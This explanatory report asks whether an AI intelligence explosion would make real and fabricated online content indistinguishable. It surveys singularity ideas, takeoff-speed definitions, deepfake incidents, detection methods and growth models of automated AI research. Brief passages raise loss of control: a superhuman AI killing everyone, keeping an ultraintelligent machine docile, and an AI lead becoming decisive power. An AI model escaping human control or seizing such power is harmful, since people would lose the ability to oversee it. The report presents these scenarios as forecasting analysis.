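# Will AI reach a singularity after which people cannot tell what is real online?

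## What the claim says and what would make it true

The technological singularity is a hypothesised point at which artificial intelligence (AI) drives change so fast that earlier ways of predicting the future fail. Mathematicians were discussing a similar idea in the 1950s. Synthetic media, meaning text, images, audio or video that AI has made or substantially altered, are a much newer subject. The claim is that AI will soon begin to improve explosively, and that from then on nobody will be able to tell whether a video, a voice, a news story or a person on the internet is real.

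That sounds like a single forecast, but it bundles four propositions that need separate evidence:

1. AI progress will accelerate explosively.
2. Real and fabricated content, persons and events online will become indistinguishable.
3. The acceleration, if it comes, will be what makes them indistinguishable.
4. The loss, if it comes, will be general and lasting.

The proposition about acceleration requires something like an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI and each improvement comes faster than the last. Rapid progress alone would not make it true. The proposition about indistinguishability is incomplete unless it specifies who is judging and what time and resources they have. A person glancing at a phone may reach a different verdict on a video than a newsroom with a day to make calls.

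The causal proposition depends on what would have happened without a singularity. If fakes would have become undetectable anyway, with AI improving at its ordinary rate, then a singularity that arrives a few years later did not cause it. Faster AI could even help people tell what is real. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, lists among the coming challenges using AI to improve society's collective epistemology (its shared means of working out what is true) rather than distort it. "General and lasting" means that the problem covers text as well as video and strangers as well as heads of state, and that it does not end after a few bad years when defences catch up.

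The prediction combines several claims, so it can be no more probable than the least probable of them. Someone who gives the acceleration a 70% chance, and each of the three further claims a 70% chance if the earlier ones are true, must give the whole prediction about 24%.

### What "singularity" means

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a formula has no value. For example, 1/x grows without bound as x shrinks towards zero, and it has no value at zero. Astrophysicists use the word for the centre of a black hole. The New Republic's *The Prophet* explains that the laws of physics do not apply there.

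The earliest known use of "singularity" for technology is second-hand. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memoir of his fellow mathematician, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and the changes in how people live. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. Ulam gave no date or mechanism and did not mention thinking machines. The remark appears in a paragraph about whether future societies would still value abstract science.

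In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism for a singularity. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

"Unquestionably" is stronger than the premises justify. They establish that the machine could design a better one, but not how long the next design would take or how much better it would be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, stated the missing condition in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007): each improvement has to trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. At an average of 0.9, the process dies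 out after about ten improvements, counting the first. Determining whether AI research is above or below that threshold requires growth models and data.

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes three feedback loops, in which AI writes better AI software, designs better chips, or expands chip production. The software loop will probably start first and run fastest, because its main delay is the time needed to train a new model, while expanding chip production requires new factories. If software improvements alone cannot sustain an intelligence explosion, a slower one might still occur once AI is also improving chip technology.

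Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, accepted Good's runaway in *The Coming Technological Singularity* but was more interested in how it would limit prediction. Vinge described the singularity as the point "where our models must be discarded". Novelists who tried to extrapolate technology carefully had already run into what the essay calls an opaque wall across the future. Vinge thought the singularity required superhuman intelligence, which could come from AI, computer networks, close links between people and machines, or biology. Vinge expected it between 2005 and 2030, a period that has not yet ended. If it failed to happen, Vinge expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex design work.

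The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea and gave it a date. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) defines the singularity as a future period of technological change so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. Kurzweil based his argument on exponential growth, which he illustrated with lily pads that double in number every few days. They cover less than 1% of a lake for months, and seven doublings later they cover all of it. He held that the rate of progress itself doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring about twenty thousand years of progress at the pace of the early 2000s.

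Kurzweil based the date, 2045, on computing capacity. According to *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a summary by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, he expected that by the mid-2040s the computing capacity the world produces each year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. He rejected the early 2030s because the expansion of intelligence would not yet be profound enough. The date therefore marks where a smooth curve passes a level he chose, and nothing special happens to the curve there. He conceded that growth rates would remain finite, and the "knee" where an exponential seems to turn upwards depends on the graph's scale.

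These are three different ideas: a feedback loop, a limit on prediction and a steady exponential. Yudkowsky points out in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that their modest versions support one another but their strong versions conflict. Anyone who extends today's computing trend to 2099 is making predictions that the strong version of Vinge's limit on prediction rules out. They are also assuming that smarter-than-human designers wouldn't change the trend's pace, which contradicts the strong version of Good's feedback loop.

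Taken strictly, Vinge's version of the singularity undermines a forecast about fakes, because if nobody can foresee the world beyond the singularity, nobody can foresee that detection will have failed there. The strict version is probably too strong, since a person who cannot predict a chess program's moves can still predict that it will win. Kurzweil's smooth curve poses a different problem because it has no natural break between "before" and "after". People who announce the singularity's arrival tend to leave that break undefined too. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity", but described the transition as part of one exponential with no decisive tipping point.

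None of these authors defines the singularity by what people can tell apart online. Kurzweil comes nearest, writing that afterwards there will be no distinction "between human and machine or between physical and virtual reality". He expects this because people will merge with their technology and virtual places will become as much a part of life as physical ones, not because forgeries will deceive people. Vinge mentions in passing that comic-book writers worried about how to create spectacular effects once commonplace technology could produce anything visible. That worry is about spectacle rather than deception, and Vinge lists it among the symptoms that come before the singularity.

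### Fast and slow takeoff

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI. If people lost the ability to tell real from fake, the speed of takeoff would affect whether that loss lasted, because laws, tools and habits take time to adapt. Forethought warns that an intelligence explosion would leave little time for long deliberation or slow trial and error.

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long machines would take to go from human-level intelligence to superintelligence. *Superintelligence 6*, a summary of the relevant chapter, gives the ranges as decades or centuries for a slow takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and minutes to days for a fast one. Both the start and the end are hard to observe, since researchers disagree about what would count as human level.

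Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test in 2018 that uses economic output instead. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles in a single year. Even this "slow" doubling means growth of about 19% a year, whereas an economy growing at 3% a year needs about 23 years to double.

The two schemes can label the same events differently. Suppose world output doubles between 2030 and 2034 as companies put human-level AI to work, and far superhuman systems follow in 2035. That would be a moderate takeoff under Bostrom's calendar-based scheme but a slow one under Christiano's economic test. Yudkowsky has objected to the economic test on other grounds. He describes a path on which the economy grows at about 5% a year, with no warning in the output statistics, until a superhuman AI kills everyone.

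AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* applied a general form of Christiano's test to estimates of past world output, looking for any period in which output doubled in some number of years without ever having doubled before in four times as many. It found two such periods. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never previously doubled within 4,000 years, and it apparently did something similar between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. The Industrial Revolution did not meet the test. Figures for prehistoric output are sparse, so the dates are unreliable, but a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would be the first in about five thousand years.

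### From deepfakes to a "deepfake singularity"

A deepfake is synthetic media that misrepresents a real person or event. The British magazine Prospect traces the word's first written use to 2017, when a Reddit user named "deepfakes" pasted the face of the actor Gal Gadot onto a pornographic video. The article's writer had already heard the word at Stanford in 2015, where students said it came from male tech workers who made such videos of their female colleagues.

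Early deepfakes required money and AI expertise. People who lacked both cut ordinary footage or changed its speed, and the results became known as cheapfakes or shallowfakes. This content is also fabricated, but without AI. Conversely, an honest advertisement with a synthetic narrator is made with AI but deceives nobody, so a tool that detects AI-made content does not determine whether that content is true.

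By early 2024, anyone could make a deepfake on a dedicated website. Prospect describes a fake voicemail from President Biden that went to 25,000 phones in New Hampshire and urged people not to vote in the primary. In Hong Kong, police reported that an employee had transferred $25 million to fraudsters after a video call with deepfakes of the company's finance chief and other colleagues. The article suggests that it may soon be impossible for people or machines to tell a deepfake from the real thing, and proposes calling this a "deepfake singularity".

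In this claim, "singularity" means only a threshold after which people cannot tell what is real online. Unlike in the term's usual meaning, AI would not have to improve itself or surpass human intelligence, and the future beyond the threshold need not be unpredictable. The claim could come true in a decade of ordinary AI progress.

The way engineers build generators helps explain how fakes became so good. A generator is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and training adjusts them until the output resembles real examples. Many image and video generators use a method called diffusion. Engineers add random noise to real pictures until only static remains, and train the program to reverse the damage a little at a time. The program can then turn fresh static into a new picture, guided by a written description. Language models learn by predicting what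 comes next in real text, with an adjustment after each error. An older design for images, the generative adversarial network, trains one program to make fakes and another to distinguish them from real pictures. When the second program detects a fake, training adjusts the first to make its fakes harder to detect. In each case, training pushes the output towards the statistical patterns of real data, so visible flaws such as malformed hands tend to disappear as models and training improve.

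A generator trained on thousands of press conferences can learn what a mayor at a lectern looks and sounds like, but the press conference it generates still did not happen.

### Three senses of "cannot distinguish"

Suppose a thirty-second AI-generated video appears on a social network in which the mayor of a mid-sized city tells residents that the tap water is poisoned.

Most people who see the clip will rely on unaided judgement, which means looking, listening or reading without tools or outside information. If the generator is good enough, viewers who compare the clip with a genuine one from the same room will do no better than guessing, and in this first sense they cannot tell the two apart. Guessing gives a score of 50% when half the items are real. Researchers call this chance level, and people already score close to it on much AI content.

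Software may still be able to tell real content from synthetic when people cannot. A detector classifies content as real or synthetic from the content itself, and might find patterns in the pixels or sound that people miss. The company behind the generator may also have built in a watermark, a hidden statistical mark that software can recognise. A genuine city video might carry a provenance record, which is cryptographically signed data that identifies the device or program behind a file and lists the edits. If the mayor's clip has an intact watermark, software can use it to identify the clip as synthetic even though the clip fooled every viewer.

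If the forger used a generator without a watermark and no detector recognises its output, people can still check the clip's source and context. The account that posted it was opened yesterday. City hall has posted no warning on its own channels, and the waterworks' readings are normal. At the time in question, the mayor was opening a school in front of two hundred parents. A better video generator would not change these facts, because none of them comes from the video itself.

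A forger can also try to fabricate the context, with a copied city website and invented witnesses. That is harder, because the false sources have to agree with one another and with genuine ones the forger does not control. AI that could fabricate context cheaply and at scale would be a more serious threat than AI that only makes flawless video. Some content also has little context to check, such as a clip of an unnamed soldier on an unnamed road or a stranger's dating profile.

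People don't always use the methods they have for checking what they see. A resident may forward the mayor's clip to forty neighbours in the hour before anyone phones city hall. During that hour the public is deceived, even though the clip could have been checked.

Whether the singularity could be to blame depends largely on what "cannot tell" means. If it refers to unaided judgement, it may be true of most content before any takeoff begins, which would leave the takeoff little to cause. Prospect's phrase is stricter because machines must fail too, but it leaves out source and context. On the strongest reading, even careful investigators with tools, time and independent sources cannot tell. Better imitation of pixels and voices would not be enough to cause that. AI would also have to corrupt or imitate the independent sources against which people check a clip, and a sudden jump in its abilities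 could make the most difference there.

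## Models of a rapid AI takeoff

AI's abilities could jump if AI took over the research that improves AI. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, warned in September that this could compress years of progress into months or less. The 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close* that they wrote in a personal capacity.

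Their case combines an old philosophical argument with equations that economists use to study technological progress. The equations reduce the question of whether an explosion will happen to a few quantities that researchers can try to measure, but they cannot prove that it will.

### Good's argument, premise by premise

Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an intelligence explosion. He called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. In *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the blogger jefftk (2026) reports having only seen Good's paper cited for the paragraph that contains this argument.

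The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, split the argument into three premises:

1. Before long there will be AI, which here means a machine at least as intelligent as a person.
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+, a machine more intelligent than any person.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++, a machine as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse.

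It follows that there will be AI++. Chalmers qualified each premise with the condition that nothing gets in the way, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest in building the machines. He also kept the timescale loose. "Before long" could mean within centuries and "soon" within decades, so a person can accept all three premises and still expect a slow takeoff.

Chalmers supported the first premise by arguing that blind evolution produced human intelligence, so engineers who can plan ahead should be able to produce it too. Progress in AI since 2010 has made this premise the least disputed of the three.

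The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers assumed they would use an extendible method, one that they can improve to get more intelligent results. Unlike having children, training a neural network is extendible in this sense, because a developer can add data, computing power or better algorithms and get a more capable model.

The third premise also requires that a gain in intelligence bring at least a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent machines. Chalmers called this the proportionality thesis. If every machine can design a successor that is 10% more intelligent than itself, then after 49 generations the machines are about a hundred times as intelligent as the first. Chalmers supported the thesis by observing that modest differences in intelligence between people already make a great difference to what they design. Alan Turing, for example, helped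 to invent the computer, while most people invent nothing comparable.

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, objects that this comparison covers a narrow range of intelligence at one moment in history, so it cannot establish that the gains will stay proportional for dozens of generations. He considers it an extraordinary claim that intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate to far beyond the human level, and he thinks it needs correspondingly strong evidence. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives many examples of how design effort could produce rapid gains. According to *Summary*, a digest of Thorstad's paper, he finds that many of these examples describe rapid improvement without giving evidence that it will occur, and that others restate the hypothesis, such as the suggestion that a single software insight could be all that is missing.

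Yudkowsky takes the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously but sees a gap in the argument for it. His paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* identifies the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more ability a machine gains by using its ability to improve itself. Measuring those returns requires a unit of intelligence, and researchers have not agreed on one, so most recent models track the efficiency of AI software instead.

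### The standard growth model

Let A stand for the level of AI software. When A doubles, the same hardware can do twice as much AI work of a given quality. Let E stand for research effort, counted in researchers or their equivalents. The standard model is:

dA/dt = E^λ × A^(1−β)

The left side is the speed at which A rises. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much adding researchers increases that speed. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies it by 2^λ. Economists usually put λ at 1 or below, because researchers duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas become harder to find as A rises. With β = 1, a fixed team adds the same amount to A every year, which is a shrinking percentage of the total. The economist Charles Jones introduced this equation in 1995 to describe technology in general.

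The ratio λ/β, called r, measures the returns to research. If effort grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows r times as fast, so A doubles r times for each doubling of effort. Researchers can therefore estimate r from historical records without knowing λ and β separately.

Now suppose that AI does all the research and the amount of hardware stays fixed. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E is proportional to A. Replacing E with A, and leaving out a constant, gives:

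dA/dt = A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, A^(λ−β). If λ > β, or equivalently r > 1, the growth rate rises with A and each doubling is quicker than the last. If r = 1, growth is exponential. If r < 1, A keeps rising but each doubling takes longer.

Small differences in r have large effects. Take β = 1 and a first doubling that lasts six months:

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings | Equation diverges |
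|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | about 15% longer | 21 months | 121 months | never |
| 1.0 | the same | 6 months | 60 months | never |
| 1.2 | about 13% shorter | 1.7 months | 35 months | at about 46 months |

Ten doublings multiply A by 1,024. Even with r at 0.8, fully automated research would make AI software about a thousand times as efficient within roughly ten years. With r at 1.2, it would take less than three years. Each doubling would also take less time than the last, and the lengths of all the doublings add up to about 46 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into that time, so the equation diverges, meaning that A passes every finite number.

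The value of r determines whether growth speeds up, but the difference between λ and β determines how sharply. If β were 0.5 instead of 1, with r still at 1.2, each doubling would take only about 7% less time than the one before.

No real quantity becomes infinite. Hardware speed is limited, some problems have to be solved in sequence, and every task needs some minimum amount of computation. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that r must therefore eventually fall below 1. Thorstad counts physical constraints among the reasons for doubting an explosion, but the strength of that objection depends on how far away the limits are. With r at 1.2, software would reach a thousand times its starting efficiency at month 35 and a million times at month 43. A ceiling at either level would prevent the divergence at month 46, but most of the explosion would already have happened. In practice, growth would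 slow somewhat before reaching the ceiling.

The equation also treats improvement as continuous, while AI improves in rounds. A system helps design its successor, which the developer must train before it can start work. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) calls the length of a round the generation time. If rounds have a minimum length, only a finite number fit into any finite period. Each adds a finite amount to A, so A cannot become infinite in that time, however large the gains.

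Ord proves that this step-by-step model diverges only if A grows without limit over the rounds and the generation times add up to a finite total. Halving the time at every round gives a finite total. In a toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers take two years to double the speed of chips. They then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. The model diverges after four years. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also approach zero, but their sum grows without limit, so the model never diverges. Ord considers it highly unlikely that anyone can bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero.

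A fixed generation time still allows progress to accelerate, because each round can bring a larger gain than the last. Ord therefore thinks the default outcome of such a feedback loop is growth that is faster than exponential but never diverges. In the example with r at 1.2, the doubling time falls below three months after about two years. Chan and colleagues say today's long training runs last three months or more. To stay on the smooth curve after that, developers would need shorter runs, successors that more than double A, or ways to improve a model without retraining it from scratch.

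### Diminishing returns and the value of r

Thorstad's main empirical objection to the proportionality thesis is that good ideas become harder to find. His evidence includes *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which found that doubling the density of computer chips took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in the early 1970s.

The 18-fold increase in research effort is about four doublings, and chip density doubled about twenty times over the same four decades, which implies an r of roughly 5. Bloom and colleagues measured effort by research spending, which includes equipment, so r for researchers alone would be lower. Still, ideas can become much harder to find while r stays above 1. The outcome depends on whether the research workforce grows quickly enough to compensate.

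In the Forethought report *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson concluded that the feedback loop in AI software could overcome diminishing returns. In related Forethought work that year, Davidson used a central estimate of 1.2 for r, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. He started from the research group Epoch AI's estimate of about 1.4 for image-recognition software. He raised it to allow for improvements that the efficiency data miss, and lowered it because the historical gains came while computing power was also growing.

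The September warning relies on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) for three areas of AI research. The central values run from 1.2 to 1.9, with wide 90% intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last interval excludes values below 1. Davidson and Eth also co-wrote the warning, so it is not a fully independent confirmation of their earlier conclusion.

Chan and colleagues used averages of these estimates, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, to calculate how fast progress could accelerate after full automation. Each doubling would take about 76% as long as the one before. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how quickly software improvements double the efficiency of AI training. Progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months, and the equation diverges two months later.

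The λ of 1.40 is somewhat doubtful. It means that doubling the number of researchers would multiply the speed of progress by 2.6, although duplicated work and coordination should mean that the speed less than doubles. Computing power grew at the same time as the number of researchers, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from computing power. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this would bias r upwards. If λ is capped at 1 and r stays the same, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months instead of 17. If the true value of r is below 1, the tenfold acceleration never happens.

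Other errors could push the estimate in either direction. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in each area, which leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas helped. Most estimates cover only the main training stage and miss later improvements, such as better tools for a finished model, so the true r could be higher. Economists have also tested these models on growth rates of a few per cent a year, and an intelligence explosion would be far outside that range.

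In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) is much more sceptical. He estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In terms of Yudkowsky's chain reaction, each improvement would trigger only 0.1 to 0.2 further ones on average, so AI would add at most a quarter to the progress that people and new hardware make. Naam also argues that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and computing power, and that better AI may be necessary just to prevent a slowdown.

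The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas made a similar case in November. According to the economics writer Noah Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), they found that AI progress has accelerated, but that each further unit of progress requires more resources and ideas in AI research are probably becoming harder to find.

Part of this dispute is about timing. Chan and colleagues agree that AI does not yet contribute enough to research to trigger an explosion, but they think the newest systems are probably approaching that level. Naam doubts that even fully autonomous research would trigger one, though he admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be doing the same. His observation that there was no sign of acceleration is already out of date, since METR, an independent evaluator, confirmed in November that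 progress at Anthropic had sped up and attributed most of the increase to AI.

Naam also argues from history. *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes an earlier example of his, the chipmaker Intel. Its engineers use computers to design faster chips, which make the computers better at design. Decades of this cycle have produced steady growth without an explosion. Chan and colleagues reply that computers did only part of Intel's work. As AI takes over a growing share of AI research, each improvement speeds up more of the process that produces the next one. That is a good answer if AI can eventually do nearly all of the research, and if the research requires little besides researchers.

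### The compute bottleneck

The growth model assumes that more researchers are enough, but researchers also need computing power (compute) to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists possible bottlenecks, including compute for experiments, for training new models and for running the AI researchers. A million AI researchers sharing chips meant for a few thousand people may spend most of their time waiting for results.

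How much this matters depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Economists describe it with a production function, a formula that gives the output from each combination of inputs. If L is research labour and K is compute, effective research effort is:

F = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ (gamma) sets the relative weight of compute, and σ (sigma) measures how easily one input can replace the other. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case a shortage of one limits the value of the other.

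Suppose both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight, and only labour increases. With σ at 0.5, increasing labour tenfold raises effort from 1 to only 1.8, and increasing it a thousandfold raises effort to just under 2, the upper limit. With σ at 2, the same increases raise effort to 4.3 and 266. Rapid growth in the number of AI researchers would therefore soon add almost nothing to effort in the first case, but would keep raising it in the second.

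Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out the exact conditions for an explosion. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires r above 1, as in the simple model. If σ is below 1, it requires a negative β, meaning that ideas become easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, since human researchers alone could then have caused an explosion.

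The estimate of σ, which measures how easily compute and labour can replace each other, uses 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Compute and labour are probably substitutes if companies use much more compute per employee when it gets cheaper, and probably complements if the mix hardly changes.

The result depends on what counts as the second input. When Whitfill and Wu used the raw amount of compute, they estimated σ at 2.58, well into the range where an explosion is possible. When they used the number of experiments a company could run on models close in size to its largest, they estimated σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

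The estimates conflict because they price compute differently. A unit of compute became much cheaper relative to a researcher's wages, and companies shifted their spending towards compute, which suggests that they were substituting it for people. But their largest models grew so quickly that a nearly full-size experiment became more expensive relative to wages. By that measure, companies spent a growing share on the input that was getting more expensive, as one would expect if they couldn't do without it.

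Both estimates are uncertain. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, a ratio a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant over time, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89, slightly below the threshold of 1, with a different way of calculating compute prices.

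More efficient software does not automatically remove the computing bottleneck. It reduces the computing power a given experiment needs, but it also makes training larger models worthwhile, and experiments at that scale need proportionally more. Researchers could escape the bottleneck by learning more from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size predicts the full-size result, the same chips can run a thousand times as many tests. Chan and colleagues note that researchers already extrapolate from very small models in some cases and that better methods may be found, but that small tests can also mislead. They consider the evidence mixed and want companies to disclose how they divide their spending among people, experiments and AI researchers.

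### Work that AI cannot do or check

The model's other strong assumption is full automation of research. Suppose AI cuts the time needed for 90% of a research project to zero, while people still do the remaining 10% at the old speed. The project finishes ten times faster, but further improvements to the AI make no difference. Naam relies on this kind of limit when he cites OpenAI's data, which Smith summarizes as showing that AI automates only short pieces of the research process.

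*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a growth model in which research consists of many complementary tasks, some of which only people can do. Better technology increases the amount of AI research that each unit of compute provides and shrinks the share of tasks reserved for people. The first effect alone can speed up research only up to a limit, just as extra labour can when compute is scarce. In this model, an explosion requires AI to keep taking over the remaining human tasks, and running more copies of a system with fixed abilities is not enough.

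Models that track efficiency have a weakness because, as Ord points out, they describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour and not in intelligence. He still treats them as something of a lower bound, because AI systems doing research could choose to make their successors more intelligent whenever that is a better use of their time. If even a huge number of mediocre researchers cannot replace a brilliant one, gains in ability would matter more than these models imply.

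According to Chan and colleagues, work by Davidson and others in 2026 indicates that automating software and hardware research fast enough could cause an explosion even if some tasks remain unautomated for a time. But nobody has good data on which tasks those will be or how much they will slow progress.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They take the automation of AI research seriously, but do not assume that it leads to superintelligence. This gives a new reason to doubt Chalmers's third premise, because machines could become very good at designing machines that score well on tests without becoming generally more intelligent. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, also disputes the inference that general superintelligence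 will arrive soon after AI research is automated. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues the opposite in an essay that Smith quotes. AI models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, but in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous open problems in mathematics, in 88 hours. Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics in the ways that matter, because in both, AI can practise thousands of times, check the results, and persistently combine ideas from neighbouring fields. He expects algorithms to improve radically faster once AI matches the best human researchers.

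The comparison is strongest for narrow improvements. An AI agent can change a training program, run it and see whether the new version reaches the same score with less compute. It is harder to check whether a new model has better judgement, or whether a research direction will pay off in two years. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) accepts part of the objection. He rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work, because today's models lack basic abilities to learn on the job. He still expects superintelligence by 2030.

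Training data could impose a similar limit. Chan and colleagues cite projections that the amount of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress beyond 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers get around this by having models attempt problems and learn from the successful attempts. That also works for the parts of AI research that consist of programming. In biology, a model may have to wait for a laboratory experiment, so an explosion in AI software could leave some abilities far behind others.

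### From faster research to a changed world

Even if AI software improves explosively, it may not change the world as quickly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to be transformative, but argue that the pace will depend mainly on how quickly people and organisations change. A hospital that receives a much better diagnostic model still has to test it, retrain its staff and decide who is liable for mistakes.

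Chan and colleagues concede that even superhuman AI might not greatly accelerate other technologies, because experiments, supply chains and regulation all take time. But they worry that these delays affect defences more than threats. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while somebody has to manufacture vaccines and give them to people one at a time. In computer security, and possibly in the contest over fabricated content online, both sides could move at AI speed, though the defenders' own procedures could still slow them down. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, which summarises the warning, therefore recommends that governments develop measures including a speed limit on the growth of AI capabilities.

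Smith introduced Naam's post as an agnostic about an intelligence explosion, but added that AI is already superhuman in many respects and that the AI of 2040 will look godlike whether or not an explosion occurs in 2027. By November, he had become increasingly sceptical that the timing of self-improvement was the right thing for people worried about AI safety to discuss. If ordinary progress leads to the same abilities a few years later, many of the same dangers will follow.

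An intelligence explosion would also widen the gap between competitors. If the leader sped up tenfold, a developer three months behind would be missing two and a half years of progress at today's pace. Chan and colleagues fear that a state or company could turn such a lead into decisive power. A team building software to detect fakes would face the same problem if its AI were always three months older than the forgers'.

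## Measurements and forecasts of the pace of AI progress

The growth models need measurements as inputs, and AI companies hold most of the relevant records. Two sets of these records became partly public in November 2026, when the evaluator METR published an assessment of research at Anthropic, and OpenAI released a record of how well its models predict text. Both suggest that progress has been faster since about the start of the year, but they measure different things and do not fully agree.

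### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR concluded that Anthropic is likely improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the assessment, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR added that it would not be surprising if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. For the assessment, METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff working inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, from mid-August to late October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

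The public evidence that AI progress has sped up comes mainly from one index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI combines scores on many benchmarks into a single scale so that researchers can compare models tested on different benchmarks. Anthropic keeps its own version, called AECI. METR estimated that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

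The interval understates the uncertainty because the estimate also depends on how the scores are analysed. The estimate ranged from 1.1, which is barely an acceleration, to 2.9 across METR's alternative analyses. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR said this gap might arise because Anthropic's earlier figures are too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Another possible explanation is that other companies sped up less.

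Readers cannot check much of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to its opening notice, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because the information "could accelerate other AI developers". Bot Mutiny reports that the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Publishing it would not necessarily settle the matter, since METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

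Anthropic's public statements were more reassuring than its private ones. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a risk report from August. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

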